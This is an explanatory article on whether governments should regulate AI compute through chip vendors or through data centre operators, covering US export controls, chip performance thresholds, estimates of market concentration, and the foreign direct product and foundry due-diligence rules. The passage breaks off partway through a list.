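# Governing AI compute through chip vendors or through data centre operators

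## What it means to govern AI through chip vendors or through operators

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. For the most capable models, nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of work that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A government that wants to steer or monitor advanced AI can try to do so by regulating compute. It can regulate the firms that design and make the chips, such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, or the firms that operate them, such as Amazon, Microsoft and the companies that train the leading models.

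Governments have begun to combine the two approaches. The United States has for several years required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 it added a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, which extends its controls from where chips go to how data centres use the chips they already have. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change.

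### From the lithography machine to the user

Making an AI chip starts with a machine that prints circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines. Its best-known customer is TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of why governments might regulate compute, reports that TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends critically on ASML's machines.

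A chip vendor designs the chip. Nvidia, for example, designed the H100, which analysts still use as a unit of measurement, and the foundry TSMC makes it on a process customised for Nvidia, with 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon (Nvidia, 2022). The foundry or a specialist assembly company then packages the silicon with fast memory, and server makers build the finished chips into racks.

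The racks go to an operator, a firm that runs AI chips in data centres. An operator also has to secure electricity, cooling and networking. The largest operators are called hyperscalers. Some operators rent out their chips over a network, which is what "the cloud" means here, and others keep them for their own use. The next stage is the frontier developer, a firm that trains the most capable models on chips it owns or rents. Users come last, and each request they send to a chatbot is processed by chips in a data centre.

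Companies often hold more than one place in this chain. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and has other companies manufacture them. It runs them in its own data centres, rents some of them to customers, trains its Gemini models on them and sells access to those models. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds that such vertical integration is increasingly common across the whole supply chain, as are investment ties between firms at different levels. "Vendor" and "operator" are therefore best understood as roles, and one firm can hold both.

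### Which firm carries the duty, and what is the legal hook?

A vendor-side rule binds firms that design, make or sell chips. An operator-side rule binds firms that run the chips or train models on them. The labels refer to the firm that has to comply, which is often not the one the government is worried about.

A US rule on foundries shows the difference. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry that wants to ship an advanced logic chip must start by presuming that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The foundry can rebut the presumption with, for instance, a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that the Bureau has approved or authorised. The Bureau is concerned about who might end up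 using the chip, but the manufacturer has to do the paperwork and is liable for getting it wrong.

Rules also differ in their legal hook, the fact that gives a government power over a firm. The simplest hook is location. Amazon is an American company and answers to American law. Another is market access, since a foreign firm that wants European customers must accept European conditions. A third, less obvious hook is the origin of the chips. The US export-control statute covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, provided the item is subject to US jurisdiction. A data centre with no American owner, site or customer can therefore still fall under an American rule because of its chips.

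Whether a rule covers a firm like Google depends on what triggers it. If Google installs its own TPUs in its own data centres, there is no sale, so a duty that applies when a vendor sells a chip would not arise. If those data centres are abroad, Google would still be covered by a duty that applies when a chip crosses a border.

### Four properties, at different layers

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. Anyone can easily copy a published paper, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, and any capacity one customer is using is unavailable to others.

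However, the four properties are not all found at the same layer, so the layer a rule addresses determines which of them it can use.

Detectability mainly supports governing through operators. A single chip is easy to hide, but a cluster of tens of thousands draws tens of megawatts and needs cooling, permits and a building that shows up in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues caution that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there. To learn that, a government needs the operator's records.

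Whoever physically holds a chip can generally exclude others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. The vendor or its distributor holds the chip until delivery, and the operator holds it from then on, for as long as it works.

The supply chain is most concentrated upstream, where one company makes EUV machines and one foundry dominates. Sastry and colleagues also describe cloud services as a market with a few large providers, so the layers differ in degree. They acknowledge that market conditions could change, and governability with them.

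Compute is quantifiable in two senses: the capacity of a cluster and the amount of that capacity used for a particular model. The vendor's data sheet gives the speed of a chip, which can be multiplied by the number of chips to get the cluster's capacity. Only the operator and its customer can know how much went into a particular model, because that depends on how long and how hard the chips ran.

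### Measuring a chip and measuring a cluster

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. By industry convention one such step counts as two operations, hence the 2. In practice "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed that the vendor prints on the data sheet.

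Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by skipping part of the arithmetic when the numbers in a model follow a certain pattern. Without sparsity, the H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the chip is half as fast on numbers twice as long. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't gain TPP merely by computing faster on coarser numbers.

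The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in the US rules, which is 4,800. A second test covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this test, buyers could assemble a large cluster from many small chips. The rules cover graphics processors, TPUs and custom chips, whoever designed them.

TPP determines whether a rule applies to a chip. To compare whole clusters, companies or countries, analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses capacity as the number of H100s that would have the same rated 8-bit speed. A chip that just reached 4,800 TPP on 8-bit arithmetic would perform 600 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 H100e, so an operator would need about 33,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s.

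Both measures are based on peak speed and ignore memory and networking, which greatly affect what a cluster can do in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly accounted for this in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales to China of chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### Denying access and observing use

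In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a theory of when a government can turn a private company's central position into state power. They observe that global networks tend to grow lopsided, with most traffic passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

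A state needs authority over the hub both to observe others through it and to deny them access to it. This authority corresponds closely to what this subject calls a legal hook. The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that allow it to use the hub in the way it wants, and Farrell and Newman's two cases differ on this point. The United States and its European allies had both powers through SWIFT, the messaging service near Brussels that some 11,000 financial institutions used to arrange payments in 2016, as long as they agreed with one another. The United States could oblige internet companies on its own soil to hand over information without anyone else's agreement, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

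The theory fits chips somewhat awkwardly. Farrell and Newman worked with finance and communications, where each new member makes a network more useful to the rest, and they exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. They mention supply chains only as another area where anecdotal evidence suggests a similar pattern. A dominant chip vendor may be easier to displace than SWIFT, and the theory does not guarantee that today's hubs in the chip trade will last. The distinction between denying and observing still applies well to chips.

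A government can have a chip vendor refuse a sale, but after the sale the vendor loses most of its direct control over the chip, unless the hardware can report or restrict its own use. The vendor keeps some leverage because customers also want the next generation of chips. An operator runs a chip for years, and throughout that time it can see who is using the chip and can stop them. Vendor-side rules are therefore mostly a way to deny access, while operator-side rules let a government both monitor use and deny access. Vendor-side rules can still provide some information, since a government could use vendors' order books to build a register of chips.

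### One cluster under each kind of rule

Suppose a cloud company in Norway orders 10,000 H100s.

Under a vendor-side rule, the firm that exports the chips has to establish that the H100 is above the threshold and then find out who the buyer is. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that US guidance from May 2026 confirms that exporters need a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is, so an address in Norway is not enough to rule this out. If the Norwegian company has a Chinese parent, the US government can refuse the licence and the cluster is never built, which is a more thorough control than any operator-side rule can provide.

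Suppose instead that the parent is Norwegian too and the chips arrive. Six months later, the company rents all 10,000 to a customer who wants to train a large model. The exporter has no part in this transaction and will probably never hear of it. If the customer is Chinese, it can now use the chips even though none of them went to China. The US government set out to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes bringing protections for remote access into line with controls on physical shipment. The legal basis is still the origin of the chips, but the conduct at issue is now the operator's.

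The same cluster could instead fall under a Norwegian operator-side rule that applies because the company is located in Norway. The rule would not prevent the purchase, but it might require the operator to check who its customers are, report very large training runs and cut off anyone who breaks the law. The cluster would be hard to conceal because it would draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling and networking, based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues cite for a server with eight H100s.

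The operator can also work out roughly how much computing a customer has done. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations at their rated speed. If they average 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. The vendor knows the number of chips and their rated speed, but the operator also knows how long they ran and can estimate their utilisation.

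In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. They think billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size. But a provider cannot currently find out which data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

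If Norway imposes these duties and a neighbouring country does not, the customer can also move its training run there without any chips being sold, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. Another difficulty arises if the Norwegian company trains its own model, because there is then no outside customer to check and the company keeps the records of its own conduct. Heim and colleagues would treat such internal use like any other provision of compute, so that a developer could not escape the rules by owning its data centre.

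## How concentrated chip supply and chip ownership are

A rule on vendors or operators can control most of the world's AI compute only if a few firms account for most of it. Chip supply is more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia has supplied about two thirds of the capacity of all AI chips sold since 2022. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter, and it takes the five largest owners to pass 70 per cent.

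There is no public register of AI chips, so these figures are estimates. The fullest set comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps separate databases of AI chip sellers, owners and users. It puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

For Nvidia, the institute splits the company's reported quarterly revenue between chip models, using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip. It then converts the totals to H100e, counting a B200 (from Nvidia's Blackwell generation) as about 2.5.

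Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close to Huang's figure for the H100's generation and about 15 per cent below his figure for Blackwells.

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, but it buys them from Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's architecture into a manufacturable chip and orders production from TSMC. Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's reported AI revenue that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Dividing that by a modelled price per chip gives an estimate of how many it bought. The modelled price is about $4,100 for the TPU that made up most of that year's production.

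Estimates made with these methods can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed the number. In January it had raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 per cent because experts corrected its assumptions about which TPU models were in production. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure, so a difference of two or three percentage points between firms' shares means little.

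### Who supplied the chips

Epoch AI's table of sales by chip and quarter, in its January 2026 version, adds up to 10.7 million H100e for Nvidia and 2.8 million for Google through September 2025. For the last quarter of the year, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 2.96 million for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. Adding the two periods, and using the corrected Trainium2 figure for Amazon, produces these totals in millions of H100e:

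| Vendor | Sold in 2024 | Sold in 2025 | All sales to end of 2025 | Share of all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.3 | 8.9 | 13.6 | 67% |
| Google | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 18% |
| AMD | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3% |

The last two columns include Nvidia and Google chips from 2022 and 2023. For 2024 and 2025 alone, when the data cover all five vendors, Nvidia's share is 65 per cent and Google's is 19 per cent.

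Nvidia's share of annual sales was 64 per cent in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2025. Google's rose from 14 to 21 per cent, with most of the gain coming from AMD's share. Epoch AI's raw data show Nvidia's share dropping steeply from 100 per cent in 2022, but this reflects gaps in the early data. Coverage of Google effectively begins in 2023 and that of the other vendors in 2024, so Nvidia is the only company in the table for most of 2022, although Google had been running TPUs for years by then.

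Shipments of Google's TPUs have kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the institute's latest findings, reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. Across the whole market, the capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If total sales followed that trend from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, they reached about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's TPUs would then be 22 per cent of the total, about the same as Google's share three quarters earlier.

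### Who owns the chips

The five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch starts this comparison in 2024 because of the same gap in early TPU data. The older TPUs still missing from the count all belonged to Google, so their absence could explain a little of the rise.

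Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100 equivalents, or about 25 per cent. Google's own TPUs provided nearly 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four hyperscalers had bought most of their capacity from Nvidia.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any of the largest American owners. That figure leaves out chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled capacity at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the central estimate would bring the Chinese share to a little over 8 per cent. Measured by location instead of ownership, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has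 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to customs records.

Ownership is harder to estimate than sales because it requires dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue but doesn't publish a figure for each. Epoch AI therefore combines financial analysts' estimates with the companies' reported capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13 per cent to Meta, about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 per cent to Oracle. The figures for Amazon and Google are less reliable than those for Microsoft and Meta because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips, and their capital budgets don't separate this from spending on Nvidia's.

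### Who uses them

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading frontier developers, own very little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own huge fleets of chips but give only part of them to their frontier AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest run advertising and recommendation systems or, in Google's case, serve cloud customers.

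Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving their models:

| Developer | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
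| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The width of each range depends on the evidence behind it. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that figure into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year, gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on an investor memo from OpenAI, a competitor, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how they divide their chips internally.

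The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. Some chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, which leaves about 16 million H100e in service. On that assumption, the five used 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute. With a two-quarter delay, about 12 million H100e would be in service and their share would be about half.

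A rule that binds only these five developers would therefore miss most AI compute, while a rule on the five hyperscalers would cover 71 per cent of the AI compute that companies own. The developers may still be the better target for a government concerned with the most capable models, because much of the compute that a rule on them would miss goes to recommendation systems, image and video generation, and smaller language models.

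When one company offers another's AI models to its customers, it isn't always clear which company counts as the user of the compute. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own customers and runs them on its own machines. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for or control it, although including it could add up to 25 per cent. Epoch AI does count the compute used when Amazon or Google resells Anthropic's models towards Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. A law that places duties on whoever "uses" compute would have to define the user in such cases.

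The developer using a set of chips can also change much faster than their owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for itself. The chips stayed in place under the same owner, but a different developer began using them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are growing faster than the industry as a whole. Together they probably used 15 to 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20 per cent and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that the gap between how much compute is covered by rules for developers and by rules for owners could narrow considerably.

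### How many firms would a rule have to bind?

The two layers can be compared by counting how many firms, starting with the largest, a government would have to bind to cover a given share of compute. The vendor shares are in the table above. For operators, published estimates put Google's share at 25 per cent, Meta's at about 11 and the five hyperscalers' combined share at 71, which leaves 35 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Dividing this according to their purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Amazon's own chips, gives rough estimates of 18 per cent for Microsoft, 12 for Amazon and 5 for Oracle. CoreWeave is next, with 852,000 H100e (4 per cent) by Epoch AI's estimate, followed by xAI with 550,000 (3 per cent).

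| Share of compute to cover | Vendors needed | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (Nvidia) | 3 (Google, Microsoft, Amazon) |
| 70% | 2 (Nvidia, Google) | 5 (the hyperscalers) |
| 80% | 2 (Nvidia, Google) | About 12 |

Small errors could change the 70 per cent row, because Nvidia alone falls just short of that share and the five hyperscalers just exceed it. The jump in the last row is more robust, because adding CoreWeave and xAI to the hyperscalers brings coverage to 78 per cent and each further firm adds very little. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined, which would put those at less than 0.3 per cent each on average. Covering the last fifth of compute through operators would mean regulating many small companies across many countries.

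The Herfindahl index, a standard measure in competition policy, summarises the whole distribution in one number. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Chip vendors score about 4,900 (67² + 18² + 6² + 5² + 3²). Operators score about 1,260 (25² + 18² + 12² + 11² + 5² + 4² + 3²), and including the many small owners would raise this to 1,300 at most. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Chip supply is about as concentrated as a market with two equal firms, and chip ownership is about as concentrated as a market with eight.

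The main uncertainty in the data is too small to close the gap. Epoch AI leaves out several smaller vendors, which it thinks probably account for less than 10 per cent of world capacity. If they had the full 10 per cent, the index for vendors would still be about 3,900.

Both measures include chips that a duty triggered by a sale would miss. Google and Amazon designed nearly a quarter of world capacity for their own data centres, so such a duty would have covered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. A government could cover Google's TPUs by placing the duty on Broadcom, which sells Google the finished chips. The distinction between chips for in-house use and chips for sale is also becoming less clear, because Google and Broadcom decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, with deliveries likely to begin in 2026.

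### Chip design can spread while manufacture does not

More companies are designing AI chips. Microsoft has one called Maia. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, although most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. *Broadcom Q3 Results*, in the trade publication CRN, reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

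Many of these designs depend on the same suppliers. Broadcom works on the chips of Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Amazon uses two other design partners, Marvell and Alchip. TSMC manufactures nearly all the designs, including the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Those four vendors supplied about 97 per cent of the capacity in the sales table. If the vendors omitted from the table had 10 per cent of the world total and all used other foundries, TSMC's share would still be about 87 per cent. It may well be higher, because Huawei also relied on processor dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its controls, according to Epoch AI.

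If Nvidia lost half its share to five new designers of equal size, all of them TSMC customers, the concentration index for chip vendors would fall from 4,900 to about 1,700, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index for chip manufacture would stay at about 9,300. A government would lose half its coverage if it had relied on regulating Nvidia, but none if it could regulate TSMC.

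TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of this memory, compared with 80 in the H100. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The concentration index for a market of three firms cannot be lower than 3,333, the value when their shares are equal, so the memory market is highly concentrated whatever their exact shares. Further upstream, ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so that market scores the maximum of 10,000.

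The most concentrated layers of the supply chain are largely outside the United States. TSMC, ASML and two of the three memory makers are based abroad, so to control AI chips at those stages, Washington needs either the cooperation of other governments or a rule that applies to foreign companies because they use American technology. Its legal authority is simpler over vendors and owners, since four of the five vendors in the sales table and all seven of the largest owners are based in the United States.

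## Export controls on chips and the firms that make them

The United States governs chip vendors mainly through its Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The regulations apply to American designers such as Nvidia and, by a different legal route, to foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. Chips have leaked to China through both kinds of firm.

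### One sale, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory.

Nvidia starts with the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and the performance density is about 19.

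These figures determine where the chip belongs on the Commerce Control List, which has a numbered entry for each kind of controlled product. Entry 3A090.a covers chips that reach 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 TPP with a performance density of at least 5.92. The H200 meets both tests. Entry 3A090.b covers less powerful chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips, so an exporter can't avoid the rules by building a chip into a server. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes all but the fastest gaming cards from the controls.

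Nvidia then has to find out where the chips are going, where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how the buyer will use the chips. In this case the address alone means Nvidia needs a licence, because China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a presumption of denial and would almost certainly have refused a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips within set limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). The H200 qualifies comfortably, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second against a limit of 6,500. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 against a limit of 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200 is far over the TPP limit.

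To get this treatment, Nvidia must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American customers. Its total H200 shipments to China may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States, so the Shanghai order requires at least 20,000 American sales. The cap applies to each chip model and sets no absolute limit.

Several conditions concern the buyer's conduct after delivery. The Shanghai company must check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. Nvidia must list any remote users located in, or with a parent headquartered in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. These are partly rules about how an operator runs its data centre, but the vendor has to make the promises to get its licence.

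An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they can go to China. This route also helps the government raise revenue. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent of these sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a tariff increase on chips with the same performance thresholds accompanied the new policy.

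The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let them in.

If Nvidia ships without a licence, or lies to get one, the statute allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations can bring prison sentences of up to 20 years.

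### How the rules changed between 2022 and May 2026

The US government imposed the first control on AI chips in August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell its two best data centre chips to China. Export law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to impose a requirement on a single company in this way, which is quick and effective when one company has most of the market.

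General rules followed on 7 October 2022, covering chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later with a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside its rules could train AI models nearly as well as those it had controlled.

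In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-rate test from its chip export controls and added one for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the weaker tier of controls could begin to apply. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too.

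These redesigns were lawful, and any company would be expected to design for the market it is allowed to serve. But they show that vendors will design chips around a published threshold, and that regulators have to change the measure when engineers find useful performance it leaves out. The memory limit in the January 2026 policy addresses the feature that made the H20 valuable.

The most ambitious version of these controls never took effect in practice. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers it considered low-risk. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

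The announcement meant exporters could wonder whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a new section of the regulations as part of the worldwide licence, which the Bureau was no longer enforcing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the requirement still applied and always had. It also allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice.

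For a year, companies had reason to doubt one of the main barriers to indirect sales. It is hard to tell how many chips were shipped as a result. A company that had read the 2023 rule carefully would have kept applying for licences, but one that wanted to stop could have cited the doubt as a reason.

The January 2026 policy offers case-by-case review only for end users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, possibly because the new policy depends on conditions attached to a direct sale from the United States. In November 2026 the Bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in the same document that introduced its new controls on remote access.

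### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia is an American company, so the US government clearly has jurisdiction over it. TSMC is Taiwanese, makes most of its chips in Taiwan and can ship them to a third country without sending them through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US jurisdiction because TSMC makes them using American technology.

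The rule applies to an AI chip that meets two conditions. The chip must be of a controlled kind, such as one that meets the 3A090 thresholds. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant where a major component is such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines.

Modern chip factories easily satisfy the second element. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Designers mostly use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. Even ASML's EUV machines depend on a light source developed in San Diego. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "extremely challenging" to exceed its chip thresholds without American technology, software and tools. A single qualifying machine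 brings a plant's output within the rule, even if the rest of its equipment is Dutch or Japanese.

American export law can apply to a chip designed by a Taiwanese company, made by TSMC and bought by a Malaysian data centre, although none of the three is American. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule for advanced chips kept its worldwide scope when the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

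The rule gives Washington jurisdiction, but Washington still needs a way to make foreign companies obey. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, since its largest customers are American and it needs American machines, spare parts and servicing. SMIC, China's leading foundry, also uses American equipment, so the rule could cover it too. In May 2025 the Bureau warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US rules, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of export controls. Customers outside China may heed that warning. Within China, the Bureau has no practical way to inspect SMIC and can punish it only by withholding equipment it still needs.

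### What a foundry must establish before it ships

TSMC's experience with Huawei showed that jurisdiction over a foundry does little to enforce export controls if the foundry doesn't know what it is making or for whom. The United States used an earlier foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die (the silicon inside a chip package) that TSMC had made. TSMC had produced a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

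Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. The 910B, which uses one die, is commonly rated at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a third of an H100. At that rating, 2 million dies would provide about 650,000 H100e before packaging losses. That is close to the 700,000 H100e of AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 combined. The die count comes from unnamed officials, but even half that number would make this one of the largest known failures of the controls.

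The rules at the time directed foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could order a die with fewer than 50 billion transistors, then have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts kept foundries from examining the customer's design files, and even with the files, foundries could struggle to work out a chip's performance.

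The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof, with its presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled one for data centres. It applies to logic chips made on processes of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, and to those with non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the silicon surface. A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

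- The chip comes from an approved or authorised designer. The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another D:5 country, and give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to the Bureau every quarter.
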